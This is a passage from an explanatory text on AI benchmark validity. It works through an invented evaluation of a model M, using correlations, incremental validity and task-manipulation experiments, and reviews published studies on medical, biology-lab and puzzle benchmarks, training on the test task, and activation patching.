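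Controlling for the knowledge tests is a better way to find out whether R1 measures reasoning specifically. Based on the correlations already given, the partial correlation between R1 and R2, controlling for K1 and K2, is 0.32, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 0.58. This is slight evidence that the reasoning tests have something in common apart from knowledge and format. P2 still fails, and the partial correlation may be an overestimate, since two imperfect knowledge tests can't remove all the influence of a general factor.

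### Related models and the effective sample

These intervals assume 40 independent models, but many real models are variants of the same few originals. If an original is good at puzzles and bad at planning, its variants probably are too.

Suppose the 40 models are eight families of five near-identical versions. The evaluator then has about eight independent observations, and the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0.20 widens from (−0.12, 0.49) to about (−0.65, 0.83), which would make the result almost useless. Real families usually vary more than this, so the true interval's width would fall between these two.

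Large studies have this problem too. Ilić and Gignac kept fewer than one in six of the models they started with, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns kept 4,395 of the 4,576 models on his leaderboard, which represented just 64 distinct architectures. His average correlations may still be about right, but a family with hundreds of adapted versions counts hundreds of times, so he has much less evidence than the sample size suggests. An evaluator could keep one model from each family, or leave out one family at a time and see whether the result changes.

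### Differences between models and structure within one

A factor describes how models differ. It doesn't show that any single model contains a part corresponding to it. Cars with powerful engines, for instance, tend to have good brakes, because expensive cars have both. A factor analysis of road tests might find a general factor of car quality, but the engine and the brakes are still separate parts, and a fault in one needn't affect the other.

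Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Krakauer lists Thomson's theory among the main alternatives to psychological *g*. Suppose each model has 1,000 small skills that vary independently across models, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis will find a general factor that loads at about 0.71 on every test, even though no skill helps with all of them.

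Conversely, a model might use one mechanism for both puzzles and planning, while the models in the sample differ mainly in how well they read puzzles and how well they write out plans. R1 and R2 would then load on separate factors.

If R1 and R2 load on the same factor across many independent models, M's developer can use that result to support forecasts about similar models, but not to claim that M uses the same ability for puzzles and planning. Scores from other models, however many, cannot establish that claim because it is about what happens inside M.

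## Predicting results outside the benchmark

Scores from other models can still support forecasts about M. A buyer mostly wants forecasts of outcomes other than test scores, and only P3 of the four predictions concerns such an outcome. Under P3, R1 should improve predictions of success at workplace scheduling over those based on K1, the multiple-choice knowledge test, alone.

### Choosing a criterion

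*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a depression questionnaire to illustrate two ways of checking a test against a criterion. Researchers test the questionnaire's concurrent validity by comparing its scores with diagnoses made at about the same time, and its predictive validity by comparing answers about suicide with later suicide attempts. M's buyer needs predictive validity, because they have to choose a model before seeing it draw up any rotas for their staff.

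Several outcomes could count as success at scheduling. A program could check whether each rota satisfies every constraint, a manager could rate the rotas, or someone could measure how many hours the manager saves. Ratings also depend on how clearly M lays out the rota, and hours saved depend partly on the manager. *PACE* (2026), a paper on predicting how models will do at long practical tasks, similarly treats people's preference for a model as a substantively different outcome from carrying out a task, though it cites evidence that benchmark scores partly predict which models people prefer.

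Criteria also differ in how closely they resemble the benchmark. A logic puzzle that isn't in R1 is a new item, while a rota problem with all its constraints written out is a new task. In real use, a manager describes the workplace to M, forgets to mention that two employees can't work together, and then has to decide whether to trust the rota. M could solve every new puzzle and fail at rotas, or solve every written rota problem and still be of little help to the manager. P3 concerns a new task, so even a success would not establish that M is useful in an office.

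The evaluator has already set a minimum gain of 10 percentage points for P3. Before running any models, the evaluator should also fix the criterion, its scoring rule and the test that R1 has to improve on. Otherwise, the evaluator could compare R1 with both K1 and K2 and report only the comparison that favours R1.

### What R1 adds to K1

Suppose the evaluator gives the 40 models the same 50 rota problems, and a program counts how many of each model's rotas satisfy every constraint. This count correlates 0.45 with R1 and 0.50 with K1, while R1 and K1 still correlate 0.78 with each other. R1 alone explains 0.45², or about 20%, of the variation in scheduling success, so M's developer could truthfully say that R1 predicts performance on a practical task.

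But K1 on its own explains 0.50², or 25.0%. The share that two tests explain together is

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

where *a* and *b* are the tests' correlations with the criterion and *c* is their correlation with each other. For R1 and K1, this gives

(0.2025 + 0.25 − 0.351) / 0.3916 ≈ 0.259

Adding R1 raises the explained variation from 25.0% to about 25.9%. Psychologists call this kind of gain incremental validity. Here it is about 0.9 points, far below the 10-point minimum, so P3 fails.

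The gain is small because K1 already provides most of the information R1 gives about scheduling. If R1 were related to scheduling only through what it shares with K1, the two would correlate at 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.39, which is only slightly below the observed 0.45. We would expect a model that scores one standard deviation higher than another on R1 to do 0.45 standard deviations better at scheduling if we don't know their K1 scores, but only about 0.15 standard deviations better if their K1 scores are the same.

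P3 failed largely for the same reason as P2. If R1 and K1 had correlated at 0.19, as the network predicted, the same correlation of 0.45 with scheduling would have added about 13 points, and P3 would have passed. The two failures are therefore not independent evidence against the claim.

With only 40 models, the result is somewhat uncertain. If the true gain were 10 points, a study of 40 independent models would find a gain this small about one time in twenty. A buyer who has no other scores should still prefer models that do well on R1, but the result counts against the claim that R1 measures a distinct reasoning ability that helps with scheduling.

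### Correcting for unreliable measurement

M's developer might object that the measurements were too noisy. Suppose R1 has a reliability of 0.90, but the scheduling count has only 0.60, because another 50 rota problems would rank the models rather differently. Random error adds to the spread of each set of scores but not to what they have in common. The developer can undo its effect with the same correction as for P2, dividing the correlation by the square root of each measure's reliability:

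0.45 / √(0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The developer could then put 0.61 into the formula for two tests and leave the other correlations unchanged. R1 would appear to add almost 13 points to K1, and P3 would pass.

That calculation understates K1's correlation with scheduling, which is also weakened by noise in the scheduling count. If K1's reliability is also 0.90, its corrected correlation with scheduling is 0.68, and the corrected correlation between R1 and K1 is 0.87. K1 alone then explains about 46% of the variation in scheduling success, and R1 adds 0.2 percentage points. Correcting all three correlations therefore weakens the case for a distinct capability.

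The corrected figure also applies to error-free measurements, which nobody has. A buyer has M's R1 score, including its errors, so it makes sense to correct only for the noise in the scheduling count, which gives 0.45/√0.60, or 0.58. Even if this figure is right, a general factor could produce it just as well as a reasoning ability could.

### Predicting success from what each item demands

An average score predicts individual results poorly. M's 85% doesn't indicate which new puzzles M will solve. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) got much better predictions by describing what each item requires.

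"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" defines 18 scales for rating the demands of test items. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could solve an item at one level as at the level below. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters.

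Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on these items. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they took the items on which no other demand was higher than that scale's, calculated the model's success rate at each level of demand, and fitted a falling curve to those rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

For example, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model scored 90.5% on that benchmark. It scored 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where some demands reach 4 or 5. On GPQA, the science benchmark, it scored 59.1%, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, although GPQA demands less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the scientific knowledge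 that GPQA also requires.

To predict individual results, they trained a separate statistical model for each language model. It used the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested it on items, tasks and whole benchmarks that they had left out of its training:

| Left out of training | AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Individual items | 0.84 | 0.01 |
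| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting the model's average score for every item would give an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, and even on new benchmarks it was only about 4 percentage points. A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on new items but worse on new tasks and benchmarks. Kearns predicted scores on withheld subtasks of a single collection, which is an easier test than withholding whole benchmarks.

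This is good evidence that evaluators can predict results on tasks they haven't tested, but weaker evidence that there are 18 distinct abilities. The statistical model learned directly from the items' demands and each language model's successes and failures, so it didn't need the ability estimates. Zhou and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set. The other scales may help explain failures, but they add little to the forecasts.

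In the preprint, the drop on new benchmarks was mainly in models trained to reason at length, whose AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues think one cause was a shortage of very hard items. That shortage matters more now because newer models are more capable than OpenAI's o1, the most capable model they tested. They acknowledge that their scales don't fully cover some capabilities, such as navigation, and that more open-ended tasks may need better automated grading.

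Scheduling would be difficult to add because Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with several valid answers, and most workplaces could use any of several rotas. Their new benchmarks also differ from workplace scheduling in that the questions are complete and no manager is involved.

Predictions can also fail when the model is new. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the success of programming agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the software through which the model works. It reports very strong predictions for new combinations, but only if the language model and the scaffold had each appeared in the earlier data. To predict how well a newly released model will do, a buyer would have to run it on some tasks first.

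### Medical exam questions and hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues used hospital records as a criterion for MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Researchers often take a high MedQA score as evidence that a model "encodes medical knowledge". For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, Alaa and colleagues found 10 doctors' notes that listed the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models reached the right decision in those cases.

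The table gives their results for seven models. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming that the hospital accuracy covers the cases matched to every question.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Hospital accuracy after a right MedQA answer | After a wrong one (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
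| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

Across these seven models, the correlation between MedQA and hospital accuracy is about −0.06, though Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.72, so MedQA might rank models well or badly. GPT-4 often failed to answer on the hospital notes, which probably explains part of its fall from 71% to 28%.

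They also conclude that a right answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict success on similar hospital cases, because models are only slightly more accurate on those cases than on hospital cases overall. But the overall figure includes the cases that follow right answers, so this comparison understates the difference between right and wrong answers. Four of the seven models were more than twice as accurate after a right answer as after a wrong one. This may be partly because certain conditions are easy to recognise anywhere. Even so, MedQA seems better at predicting which drugs and diagnoses a model will handle well than at predicting which model is best.

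Both MedQA and the hospital test assess a model working alone, but MedQA questions contain little irrelevant information and list the possible answers, while hospital notes are cluttered and offer no options. The claim that a model knows a lot of medicine does not imply that it can find the right decision in such a note, so the results are stronger evidence against using MedQA to forecast clinical performance than against that claim. The results also depend on how cases were matched, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that two cases with the same answer may not be clinically similar.

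Hospitals are often unwilling to share records, so a criterion like this is hard to obtain. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validation results. A buyer could then look for a benchmark that had predicted performance at hospitals like the buyer's.

### People who use models for medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested members of the public who had a model to help them. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do next. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. They also gave the models the same situations directly.

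| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. A developer who had said only that these models can identify conditions from a full description would still be right. It would be wrong to claim that the models help people identify their conditions, which a test of the model alone never measured. If the developer moved from the first claim to the second without saying so, the fault lies with the second claim.

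The benchmark might still be partly at fault. A good doctor asks about symptoms that a patient hasn't mentioned, and we could reasonably expect an AI medical assistant to do the same. If the developer's construct includes drawing out missing information, a test that supplies everything at the start fails to measure part of the construct, a problem called construct underrepresentation.

In the opinion piece *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues recommend improving ecological validity, which is how well test conditions reflect real ones. For instance, a second language model could play a patient who reveals details only when asked. But Bean, Payne and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people, so such a simulation would need validating too.

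### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to carry out a model's advice by hand. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

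Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance as completing the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. When they planned the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. In the trial, 5 of the 76 participants without models succeeded (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 with them (5.2%).

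The internet group has the same role here as K1 in P3. It shows how much people could do with resources they already had. Without that baseline, the success rate of people using a model can't measure how much the model helped.

With only nine successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success or greatly reduced it. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. After seeing how few people had finished, they also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models multiplied success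 on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Fixing a prediction in advance doesn't always prevent later changes. After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of its original value because of practical limits on the materials they had supplied. They made the change before they knew which participants had used language models, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

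Leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for the trial partly based on such scores. Experts wrote many of the benchmark questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and text may be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Using the benchmarks to forecast novices' results therefore changed the claim from what a model can answer to what an untrained person can achieve with it.

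But the models also made mistakes. In molecular cloning, they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as people without models. Some of the shortfall may therefore have occurred because the benchmarks overstated the models' capability. Bean, Payne and colleagues reported how their models did alone on the same tasks as participants, but Hong and colleagues didn't, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the models and how much from the people using them.

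The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that better-trained novices might achieve more, and that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

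## Changing tasks and models to test the causal link

P1, P2 and P3 all rely on comparisons between models, which differ in size, age and preparation as well as in reasoning. In an experiment, an evaluator can keep the model the same and change one thing about the task. P4 predicts that if reasoning produces M's score, M will do worse when puzzles require more reasoning and about equally well when only irrelevant details change. An evaluator can also keep the task the same and change the model, either by training it or by altering its internal components. Borsboom's causal account requires that differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores, and these experiments test that more directly than correlations do.

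### Adding inference steps to M's puzzles

The evaluator had planned to test P4 on puzzles with three, six and ten inference steps, but ten-step puzzles are hard to write without ambiguity. Before running M, the evaluator switches to 400 new puzzles at each of two, four and six steps. The predictions still assume that M gets each inference right 97% of the time and that one error makes the final answer wrong. M and the results are invented.

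| Inference steps | Predicted accuracy | M's accuracy | Accuracy per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 89% | 85% | 96.0% |
| 6 | 83% | 75% | 95.3% |

When the evaluator changes the names in all the puzzles, M loses one point. P4 passes, because accuracy falls as steps increase and the loss from new names is below the 3-point limit. The same model attempted every puzzle, so differences in size or training can't explain why accuracy falls with more steps. A model that chose its answers by recognising familiar names would have lost much more than one point when the names changed.

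However, six-step puzzles are longer as well as harder to reason through. The evaluator can separate the effect of length from that of extra steps by padding the two-step puzzles with irrelevant sentences until they are as long as the six-step ones. If M still scores about 94%, length didn't cause the original fall. If it drops to 78%, most of that fall could come from difficulty with long or distracting text.

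M's score on six-step puzzles is also about four standard errors below the prediction. M might make more mistakes per step when it has to track more intermediate results, which would be a real limit on its reasoning. Or the longer puzzles might require something that the evaluator didn't intend to test.

### Accuracy collapse in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers argued publicly about unintended demands after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The Apple team studied large reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The team distrusted ordinary mathematics benchmarks, partly because of results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, perhaps because they had seen the older problems in training. Puzzles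 avoid some of this trouble because researchers can increase their size step by step and a program can check every move.

They used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
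- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Most experiments compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write long working, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. On small puzzles, the other models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less working, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

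But accuracy can collapse without any sudden loss of ability. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time would solve about 73% of five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles (0.99³¹), 8% of eight-disk ones (0.99²⁵⁵) and almost no ten-disk ones. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would show a sudden drop, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. On eight-disk puzzles, models typically made their first mistake at around move 40. At a rate of one error per 40 moves, they would solve only about 46% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made its first mistake sooner with twelve disks than with ten. So larger puzzles probably made individual moves harder.

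### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment he credits mostly to Claude Opus. His most damaging criticism was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Their revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their main finding survives, because most models already failed with three pairs, which requires just 11 moves.

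Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room for their answers, or had stopped early because they expected to. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a twelve-disk solution. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit itself can't explain a collapse at eight disks. An earlier version of the comment had put the largest possible puzzle at about seven disks, on the assumption that models list all their moves again at every step. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran Tower of Hanoi with 30,000 tokens, saw no truncated answers, and also concluded that token limits were not the main obstacle.

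Early stopping is harder to rule out, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the start of an answer. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in how the models choose each token caused the collapse. With this randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed on every puzzle, and on Tower of Hanoi it collapsed with one fewer disk.

Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks and got very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The full solution has 32,767 moves and would take over 300,000 tokens to write out, whereas the programs took fewer than 5,000. He concluded that the models understood the solution. The result gives some support to that conclusion, but the models could have recalled a program for such a famous puzzle from memory, as Shojaee and colleagues point out in explaining why they didn't allow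 tools.

The most informative experiment in "The Illusion of Thinking" gave the models the solution method in the prompt, so they only had to carry it out. They still failed at about the same puzzle size as before, on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, which suggests that finding the method was not the main difficulty. The results support the claim that these models could not reliably carry out long exact procedures in text, but they are much weaker evidence that the models could not plan or reason.

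The number of moves is also a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires. Lawsen notes that each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World offers many possible moves at every turn. The Blocks World instructions also specified the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the scoring program accepted any valid solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats solution length as one of three properties that limit what sequence models can learn, along with how local the moves are and how many are available.

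### Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked the model for a few moves at a time, giving it the resulting position before each new request. Each answer was short, so neither an output limit nor a tendency to avoid writing long lists should have mattered. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, usually because they moved disks back and forth, following the rules but making no progress.

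The results for River Crossing were very different. With a boat that holds four, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it looks because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for all 197 crossings. Gemini also had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat that holds two, the case Shojaee and colleagues relied on in their defence. The failure in that case was therefore specific to the models they had tested and doesn't show a limit on reasoning models in general.

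Gemini's accuracy on River Crossing did not fall steadily as the number of pairs grew. Under P4, flat accuracy counts against M, but this result shows that the rule is too crude. If a model scores near 100% at every size, each step may be easy for it, and the evaluator needs harder puzzles to learn anything. All of these experiments used models from 2025, so current models may not fail at eight disks.

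M's lower-than-predicted score on six-step puzzles could have a similarly mundane cause. Suppose the evaluator checks the transcripts and finds that the test software cut M off after 2,000 tokens on 40 of the 400 puzzles, before it answered. With a higher limit, M solves 34 of those 40, which raises its score from 300 to 334, or 83.5%, almost exactly as predicted. Without this check, the evaluator would have reported that M's reasoning deteriorates on longer problems, when the cause was a software setting. The higher limit should apply at every level, since cut-off answers may have lowered the other scores too.

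The experiment still covers only logic puzzles. If general reasoning produces M's scores on both R1 and R2, adding steps to R2's planning problems should also lower M's accuracy on them. Even if it does, M might have separate skills for puzzles and planning that are both less reliable on longer problems.

### Training on the test task

Experiments on M's puzzles don't explain why M beats other models. One possible reason is that M's developer prepared it better for tests like R1. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might include many question-and-answer exercises in the training data, or choose the data that give the best benchmark scores. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require exposure to the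 test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare older and newer models at the same level of training compute, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

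C is the compute used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score expected from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models. Every model was then trained on the same task-related data, and θ was measured again. The data were about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

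| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage before equal training | Remaining difference after it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the effect deliberately by giving the extra training to copies of the older models. The copies then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they gave both groups the same training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points.

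The results for ARC and HellaSwag are especially useful because only the format changed. ARC consists of school science questions. The usual scoring for both benchmarks checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation, without showing it the options. Newer models had almost no advantage under this scoring. The advantage appeared only when the options were listed with the question, and it nearly disappeared from MMLU when the options were removed and the answers were scored the same way. The newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more. Correlations between benchmarks could only suggest such a method effect, but the researchers produced and removed this one by changing the format. For M, the corresponding experiment would be to give R1's puzzles without options.

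The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model mathematics as well as making it familiar with the test. The scores would also converge if the older models had been worse at mathematics and the training taught them what they lacked, so equal scores after training don't prove that the models were equally capable before it.

### Preparation without a large training set

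In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) use a reinforcement learning method that gives a model much less new information. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely. The model first practises on one example with a known answer. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and the method rewards its most common answer, whether or not it is right. Because the model isn't given the correct answers at this stage, a large improvement suggests that it could already solve many of the problems but did so inconsistently or in the wrong format.

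They applied the method to a mathematical base model from Alibaba's Qwen family and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. At the 7-billion-parameter scale, the further-trained versions originally led by 27 points on average. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost vanished. The comparison is imperfect because the 27-point figure comes from scores published in other papers. The versions trained on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so some further training seems to add ability that this preparation can't.

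Practising on a test's own questions could improve accuracy on those questions alone. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split one benchmark in half, let models practise on one half, and found nearly the same accuracy on the other. They also found that the results of ordinary training with worked examples depend heavily on the choice of examples. The same small model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points across four training sets. An evaluator who prepares models this way could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the training set.

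### How equal preparation changes rankings

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 trained models. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

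The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked roughly 88% of model pairs in the same order instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The first principal component, which was related to training compute, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Unequal preparation had therefore made the models' strengths look more different than they were after training.

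The mathematics results, however, suggest a separate reasoning ability. Before the training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other (0.55) no better than with other kinds of benchmark (0.57 on average). Afterwards, they agreed with each other at 0.84 and with the others at about 0.72. Equal preparation thus revealed some discriminant evidence that had been hidden. But this evidence comes from a single pair of benchmarks, and the nine language-understanding benchmarks showed almost no such difference.

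Similar training might have made the models artificially alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted recent text from sources such as Wikipedia before the extra training. For base models, the ranking on this test agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the training (an average τ of 0.78), so the order seems to reflect something the models already had. The agreement was weaker, at 0.51, for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of training problems, such as many models not improving. Leaving these out may make the method look more dependable than it is.

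### Present capability or potential

Zhang and colleagues say that training before testing measures a model's potential, and that testing it as released is still the way to find out whether it is ready to use. Suppose the evaluator trains M and N on the same 5,000 new logic puzzles, after which M scores 88% on R1 and N scores 87%. M's original 15-point lead then came mostly from preparation. A company that plans to train its own version has little reason to prefer M, but a buyer who will use the models as released should still expect M to be much better at such puzzles.

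M's developer made a claim about the version released on 1 March, so the trained version's score can't be evidence for it. But the experiment weakens one argument for the claim. If brief training on puzzles removes nearly all of M's lead, that lead is poor evidence that M reasons better than N, and there is less reason to expect M to outperform N at planning too. The evaluator could test this by training both models on puzzles, but not on planning problems, and then comparing them on R2.

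The distinction also matters when a model scores badly. Wang and Heckel report that some base models do poorly at first on a test of clinical diagnosis, but reach an accuracy comparable to doctors' after preparation. Such a model has potential for diagnosis, but using it in a hospital without the preparation would be dangerous.

### Altering a model's internal components

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of components. Researchers with access to these internals can disable a component, or replace its activations on one input with those from another.

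Suppose M gets two puzzles that are the same except that the red box is empty in the first and full in the second, which changes the answer. A researcher copies some activations from M's run on the second puzzle into its run on the first. If M now gives the second puzzle's answer, those activations carry information about the box, and M uses that information. If copying the same number of activations from elsewhere in M has no effect, general disruption to M's processing is unlikely to explain the change.

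To support the claim about general reasoning, a component would have to matter for more than one kind of task. Here are two invented outcomes from disabling one component of M:

| Test | M intact | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (puzzles) | 85% | 45% | 45% |
| R2 (planning) | 80% | 42% | 79% |
| K1 (facts) | 82% | 81% | 81% |

Outcome A suggests that M uses the same component for puzzles and planning but hardly needs it for facts. Outcome B suggests that M uses the component for puzzles but not for planning. That would count against the developer's claim, though M might have a backup that takes over when the component fails.

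Even outcome A would not prove that the component does reasoning. It might only help M read lists of conditions, which both puzzles and planning problems contain. To test this, the researcher could combine this experiment with the changes in task demand. If disabling the component hurts six-step puzzles much more than two-step puzzles padded to the same length, it probably helps with inference rather than reading.

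Most real results of this kind concern much narrower abilities, such as Freiesleben's example of addition. Finding a mechanism for addition can support the claim that a model calculates sums instead of recalling them, and may help predict which sums it will get wrong. But reasoning also involves deciding that a problem calls for addition, choosing what to add and noticing when the result makes no sense. Knowing how a model adds reveals little about whether it can do any of these.

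Even simple factual knowledge may not be a single thing inside a model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became available in six question formats during a model's training. When the model could already retrieve a fact in another format, it could also retrieve it in multiple-choice questions by the expected point in 72% of cases, but in sentence completion in only 32%. These figures come from the model's answers, not from altering its components, so they can't show where it stores the facts. But they are a reason for caution about assuming that one mechanism serves logic puzzles, staff rotas and legal arguments.

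Outside evaluators usually can't run such experiments on leading commercial models. For most of their models, Shojaee and colleagues could study only the output text, because the companies' interfaces hid the models' internal states. An evaluator of M would have the same problem unless M's developer granted deeper access.

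## Revising the theory, the test or the claim after a failed prediction

The evaluator of M found that P1 and P4 passed, P2 failed, and P3 failed because R1 added almost nothing to K1's prediction of scheduling success. The developer could blame the tests, the network or the claim, but the results alone don't show which is at fault.

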